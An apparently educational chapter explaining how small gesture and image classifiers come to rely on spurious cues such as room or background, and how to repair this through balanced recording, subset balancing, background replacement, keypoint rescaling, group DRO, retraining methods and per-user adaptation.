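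A test that changes one thing at a time can miss cues that change together. Suppose all the kicks took place in the corridor under a yellow lamp, and all the punches in the classroom under a white one. The classifier gives 1 point for the legs, 2 for the wall and 2 for the lamp, adding points for features seen with kicks and subtracting them for features seen with punches. It outputs "kick" if the total is positive. A kick in front of the classroom wall under the yellow lamp scores 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, and a kick in the corridor under the white lamp also scores 1. Both are classified correctly, although the classifier relies mostly on the surroundings. If both the wall and the lamp change, the total falls to 1 − 2 − 2 = −3 and the kick is misclassified. Swapping the whole scene therefore reveals the problem, and testing the combinations separately then shows how the cues work together. Five properties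 with two settings each have 32 combinations, of which the baseline and the single changes cover only six.

Testing can also miss a problem when the testers resemble the builders. If 10% of users are at least six feet tall, a random group of ten testers has a 35% chance of including nobody that tall. A builder's friends are not a random sample, so the chance of missing tall people may be higher. Rotating the auditors, as the teenagers did in their workshop, brings in different testers, but only from the people in the room. The teenagers could discover the glove's trouble with tall players only because at least one tall person tried it.

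## Repairs: new data, changed inputs and retraining

Once tests suggest that a classifier relies on a spurious cue, the builder can record new examples, remove the cue from the input, or change how the classifier is trained. For a small classifier, recording new examples is usually best, because most retraining methods rely on examples in which the cue and label don't follow the usual pattern, and a small dataset has very few of them.

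### A recording plan that breaks the link

In the imaginary set of 40 clips, 18 of the 20 kicks were filmed in the corridor and 18 of the 20 punches in the classroom. Adding more frames from these clips, or more clips in the same proportions, would not weaken the link between place and move. Filming 16 more kicks in the classroom and 16 more punches in the corridor would give 18 clips of each move in each place, so the place would no longer help predict the move.

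A builder starting afresh can plan for this by recording one short session for each combination of gesture, room and person. Two gestures, three rooms and four people require 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 sessions, and five repetitions per session produce 120 clips. The table shows which gesture each person performs first in each room. The other gesture follows straight afterwards.

| Room | Person A | Person B | Person C | Person D |
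|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Kick | Punch | Kick | Punch |
| Classroom | Kick | Kick | Punch | Punch |
| Gymnasium | Punch | Kick | Punch | Kick |

Every person performs both gestures in every room, so even knowing both the room and the person predicts the gesture only half the time. Alternating the order keeps tiredness and fading daylight from being associated with one gesture. The camera and lamps should stay in place between gestures.

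The plan cannot remove a cue that appears wherever the gesture is recorded. If people step back to make space for a kick, they look smaller in every kick clip. A mark on the floor showing where to stand fixes that. If a friend holds a pad for the kicks, the friend should also stand there for the punches, and should be absent for both gestures in half of the visits.

The builder can also use the same 24 sessions to test the classifier on a person and a room that are both absent from its training data. The builder sets aside person A and the corridor, trains on the other three people in the other two rooms (12 sessions), and tests on person A in the corridor (2 sessions). Repeating this for all 12 pairs of person and room tests each clip once. The builder can then train the final classifier on all 24 sessions.

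A balanced dataset can still lack variety. If one person performs both gestures in one room, the classifier cannot use the person or room as a shortcut, but the data covers no other people or rooms. Even four people provide limited variety. Kang and colleagues cite activity-recognition research in which adding people to the training data helped more than adding recordings of the same people.

### Balancing by deletion

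If nobody can record again, the builder can delete examples until each combination of class and cue, such as kicks in the corridor, has the same number. The smallest of these groups in the original 40 clips contain two clips each, so a balanced set would have only eight.

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested the effect of training on only part of a dataset, using ten datasets with known spurious cues. When they kept a random 40% of the Waterbirds training images, accuracy on the worst group was 58.2%. Choosing the 40% to balance the groups as far as the rare ones allowed raised that accuracy to 83.3%. When they kept the 40% that were easiest for a first network, it was only 30.2%.

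The last result suggests that a beginner who follows the natural habit of deleting photos that "confuse" the classifier may be removing the exceptions that discourage it from relying on the shortcut.

Balancing the groups raised worst-group accuracy on seven of the ten datasets and lowered it on three. In very small subsets, choosing the hardest examples from each group gave worse results than choosing at random with the same balance. On Waterbirds, these subsets contained roughly 100 to 500 images, about as many as a beginner's whole collection. Dharmasiri and colleagues point out that the hardest examples often include mislabelled or very unusual ones. It therefore seems safest to check the labels by eye and then choose at random within each group.

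### Replacing the background

Cutting the person or object out and putting it on a plain colour removes the scenery, but then a program has to find the object every time someone uses the classifier. Roder and Schweighofer change only the training images, so the finished classifier can take ordinary photos. Their method, AutoBackSwap, works like this:

1. A person divides a few hundred training images into a 16 by 16 grid and marks the squares that contain the object.
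2. A small network learns from these markings and marks the remaining images.
3. The method cuts out the object with a tight mask, to bring along as little background as possible. It cuts the background with a looser mask, so that no part of the object stays behind.
4. An image-generating program fills the hole in each background.
5. During training, the method rotates, resizes and shifts each object at random and pastes it onto a background. It picks a class at random and then a background from that class's photos, so each class's scenery appears equally often behind every kind of object.

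One person marked 287 Waterbirds images in just over four hours, a little under a minute each. The table compares the method with ordinary training, stronger random changes (blending photos and altering colours), and an earlier method by Chang and colleagues that needs an exact outline for every training photo.

| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 5% of training images mismatched | No mismatched images |
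|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Stronger random changes | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

AutoBackSwap hardly needed the exceptions, which is its main advantage for a small dataset. The stronger random changes did harm when there were no exceptions, so altering images without targeting a particular cue is not a reliable repair.

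The gains on the other two datasets varied. On a new dataset of four vehicle types in four kinds of surroundings, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.5% to 87.2%. On Spawrious, the dataset of dog pictures, it rose from 34.5% to 72.5% in one of the six tests but did not improve in the easiest (89.1% before, 88.9% after).

These results may overstate how well the method works. Waterbirds images show birds pasted onto backgrounds, and the other two datasets are computer-generated, so none of the tests used natural photos. Roder and Schweighofer also chose their settings by hand on the version of Waterbirds that has exceptions, then reused them on the version without exceptions, so the exceptions indirectly contributed something to the 92.2% result.

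Careless marking can spoil the repair. Accuracy dropped sharply when the markings covered only squares that the bird filled completely, probably because parts of birds stayed in the backgrounds. Marking too much lowered accuracy only slightly. Filling the hole with the photo's average colour, a simpler method, lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two percentage points.

Replacing the background leaves every cue on the object, including the light that fell on it. Kevin's blue coat triggered the class for his blue origami, so this repair would have helped him only if he had marked just the paper as the object. Subtracting an empty-room recording from Wi-Fi signals is a similar repair and leaves similar cues in place.

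### Centring and rescaling keypoints

To remove a person's position and apparent size from raw joint coordinates, the builder measures every joint from the midpoint of the hips and divides by the length of the torso:

p′ = (p − c) / T,

where p is the joint's position in the image, c the midpoint between the hips, and T the distance from c to the midpoint between the shoulders.

Suppose two people make the same kick, one close to the camera and the other further back. Positions are in pixels, counted from the left and top edges of the image.

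| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the hips | (90, 130) | (140, 120) |
| Midpoint of the shoulders | (90, 70) | (140, 80) |
| Torso length | 60 | 40 |
| Raised foot | (150, 100) | (180, 100) |
| Foot after centring | (60, −30) | (40, −20) |
| Foot after rescaling | (1.0, −0.5) | (1.0, −0.5) |

For both people, the foot is now one torso length to the side of the hips and half a torso length above them.

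Centring the pose and scaling it by torso length does not remove differences in body proportions. Someone whose legs are 20% longer for the same torso would have the foot at (1.2, −0.6). If a person's torso tilts 60 degrees towards the camera, it looks half as long, which doubles all the other values. If the joint finder misplaces a hip, the error now shifts all the joints. The confidence values are unchanged, and the code still has to choose whose skeleton to use. Centring can also discard useful information, such as the height of a jump.

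*Practical and Rich User Digitization* (Ahuja, 2023) describes a system that detects raised hands in classrooms. For every pair of eight upper-body joints, the system records the direction from one joint to the other and the distance between them, divided by the distance from nose to neck. Ahuja calls these measurements essentially independent of body size and distance from the camera. That holds for overall size but not for body proportions, and the thesis does not measure how much accuracy the rescaling adds.

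Teachable Machine's pose classifier does not take a list of joints, so a builder would need a tool that passes on the coordinates.

### Weighting the worst-served group

Retraining methods keep the inputs as they are and give the exceptions more influence. (Generative classifiers change what the model learns instead.) The best-known is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, over all examples. Group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

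L = max over groups g of (1/n_g) × Σ loss(i), summed over the examples i in g,

where n_g is the number of examples in the group. If the 36 regular clips have a loss of 0.1 and the four exceptions a loss of 2, the ordinary average is only 0.29, but L is 2.

Switching abruptly from group to group makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues adjust the groups' influence gradually:

1. Give every group the same weight.
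2. Take a training example and compute its loss.
3. Raise its group's weight, by more if the loss is high, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss, in proportion to the group's weight, and return to step 2.

This method fails if the network memorises the exceptions, because then no group has a high training loss. In the original Waterbirds study, its worst-group accuracy was 76.9% with standard settings, and on celebrity photos it did no better than ordinary training. Stopping early raised the Waterbirds figure to 86.0%. A strong penalty on large weights gave 84.6%, and adding a term that favours small groups raised that to 90.5%.

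Drawing training examples from each group equally often provides much of the benefit of group DRO. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, this simpler method reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ordinary training with comparable tuning.

### Training twice

Group DRO requires someone to label the cue, such as the place, for every training example. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the classifier's own mistakes instead:

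1. Train a network briefly in the ordinary way.
2. List the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new network on the same data, with each listed example repeated λ times.

The second network therefore minimises

λ × Σ loss(listed examples) + Σ loss(other examples).

Training of the first network must stop before it memorises the exceptions, or the list of training images it misclassifies will be empty. On Waterbirds, the list included 87.5% of the training images of waterbirds on land. These images made up 19.1% of the list, compared with 1.2% of the training set. Retraining raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 72.6% to 86.7%.

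The method still needs some cue labels, because Liu and colleagues chose λ and the stopping time by worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5%. A validation set of 119 labelled images was enough, but with half as many it dropped to 76.0%. The list can also include mislabelled examples, which then count λ times.

### Retraining only the last layer

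Deep feature reweighting, which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced, assumes that a biased network has learned to detect the intended cue but gives it too little weight in the last layer. The builder trains the network as usual, then retrains only the last layer on equally many examples from every group, ideally ones the network has not trained on.

A beginner's tool trains only a small layer on top of a frozen network. Training that layer on a newly recorded, balanced dataset therefore has nearly the same effect as last-layer retraining, provided the frozen network can distinguish a raised leg from a raised arm.

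The method needs some mismatched images in its training data, such as waterbirds on land backgrounds. In Roder and Schweighofer's comparison, it scored 90.7% on the worst group of the standard Waterbirds dataset, but only 15.1% when the training data had no mismatched images. Group DRO fell from 82.2% to 27.6%.

Delzer and Bender tested what happens when the rare groups have very few training images. In four of their datasets, each of the two rare groups had eight, so the balanced set used to train the last layer contained only 32 images, eight from each of the four groups. The fifth dataset, of microscope images of egg follicles, had at least 93 training images in every group. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four groups.

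| Class and spurious cue | Before repair | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% |
| Smiling; watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour tint | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% |
| Follicle's stage; follicle's size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% |

Retraining the last layer helped most where it had the most exceptions to train on. The comparison was somewhat unfair to this method, because the balanced sets reused images that the networks had already seen in training. The networks were also trained from scratch, and a pretrained network might have more useful features.

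A newer method did best on most of the datasets. It generates altered images that change the classifier's answer, uses a teacher to check whether the class has really changed, and trains the classifier on the images where it has not. This raised the figure in the first row to 94.5%. But the method requires training an image generator, and Delzer and Bender made four altered images for each of the 1,000 originals. They used an unbiased network as the teacher, whereas a builder would have to judge thousands of images by eye.

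### What a builder with 100 examples can supply

A builder might have 100 clips, 50 of each move, with five exceptions per move. If the builder keeps a fifth of the clips for validation, four exceptions per move go to training and one goes to validation.

| Method | Labels needed besides the class | Result with these clips |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | The cue for every training and validation clip | Four exceptions per move, which are easy to memorise |
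| Training twice | The cue for every validation clip | One exception per move to guide the settings |
| Last-layer retraining | The cue for enough clips to form a balanced set | A balanced set of 16 clips |
| Background replacement | The object's position in some or all clips | No exceptions needed |

Labeling 100 clips by room takes only a few minutes. The obstacle is that too few clips break the usual pairing of action and room, and filming kicks in the classroom for ten minutes would help more than any of these training methods. The methods make more sense for data that nobody can collect again, such as old medical scans.

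### Adapting a sensor classifier to a new user

A sensor classifier that loses accuracy on unfamiliar people can learn from a new user's data. Kang and colleagues trained a network on data from all but one person and froze every layer except the last. They then used that person's labelled movements to update the last layer, once for each two-second window as it arrived.

| Dataset | Accuracy on the new user before | After |
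|---|---|---|
| RecGym, gym exercises | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| QVAR-Gesture, hand gestures | 67.1% | 84.0% |
| Ultrasound-Gesture, hand gestures | 91.9% | 95.7% |

The training ran on a small low-power processor and took less than a fifth of a millisecond per update. Most of the effort goes into labelling. Kang and colleagues call the method "few-shot", but it used 40% of each new user's recordings. That is about 320 labelled examples per person in the ultrasound dataset, which has 5,600 samples from seven people.

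On QVAR, adaptation recovered about two thirds of the accuracy the classifier had lost on people outside its training data. On RecGym, the adapted classifier surprisingly did better than the roughly 91% scored by a classifier tested on a new session from a person in its training data. This may be because the adaptation and test windows came from the same sessions. The windows also overlapped by half, so some test windows may have shared readings with the adaptation data. The gain could therefore be smaller on another day.

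The new user has to perform every movement during calibration. If a tall player calibrated the basketball glove with only slam dunks, this could create a shortcut in which the glove classifies readings from long-armed players as dunks.

### Matching the repair to the fault

Group DRO, training twice and last-layer retraining address shortcuts by shifting weight between examples the builder already has, so they cannot fill a coverage gap. If no tall player wore the glove during data collection, there are no throws by tall players to give more weight. Adapting the classifier to each user fills that kind of gap.

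New recordings can both weaken the link between a class and a particular room or person and widen the training data's coverage, if they include every class in each new room and with each new person. If only one class gains new rooms or people, the classifier may learn to associate them with that class. Replacing backgrounds breaks the link between class and scenery, and also widens coverage if the new backgrounds come from places outside the original dataset. Rescaling keypoints removes apparent size as a cue and makes a person at an unfamiliar distance look like those in the training data.

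None of this fixes a joint finder that merges two bodies. The builders of the teenagers' fighting game would first have to check whether the skeleton was correct when a friend stepped into view. If the skeleton was wrong, they would need a different joint finder or a rule for choosing the player. If it was right, or if the game used whole images, they could record every move both with and without the friend.
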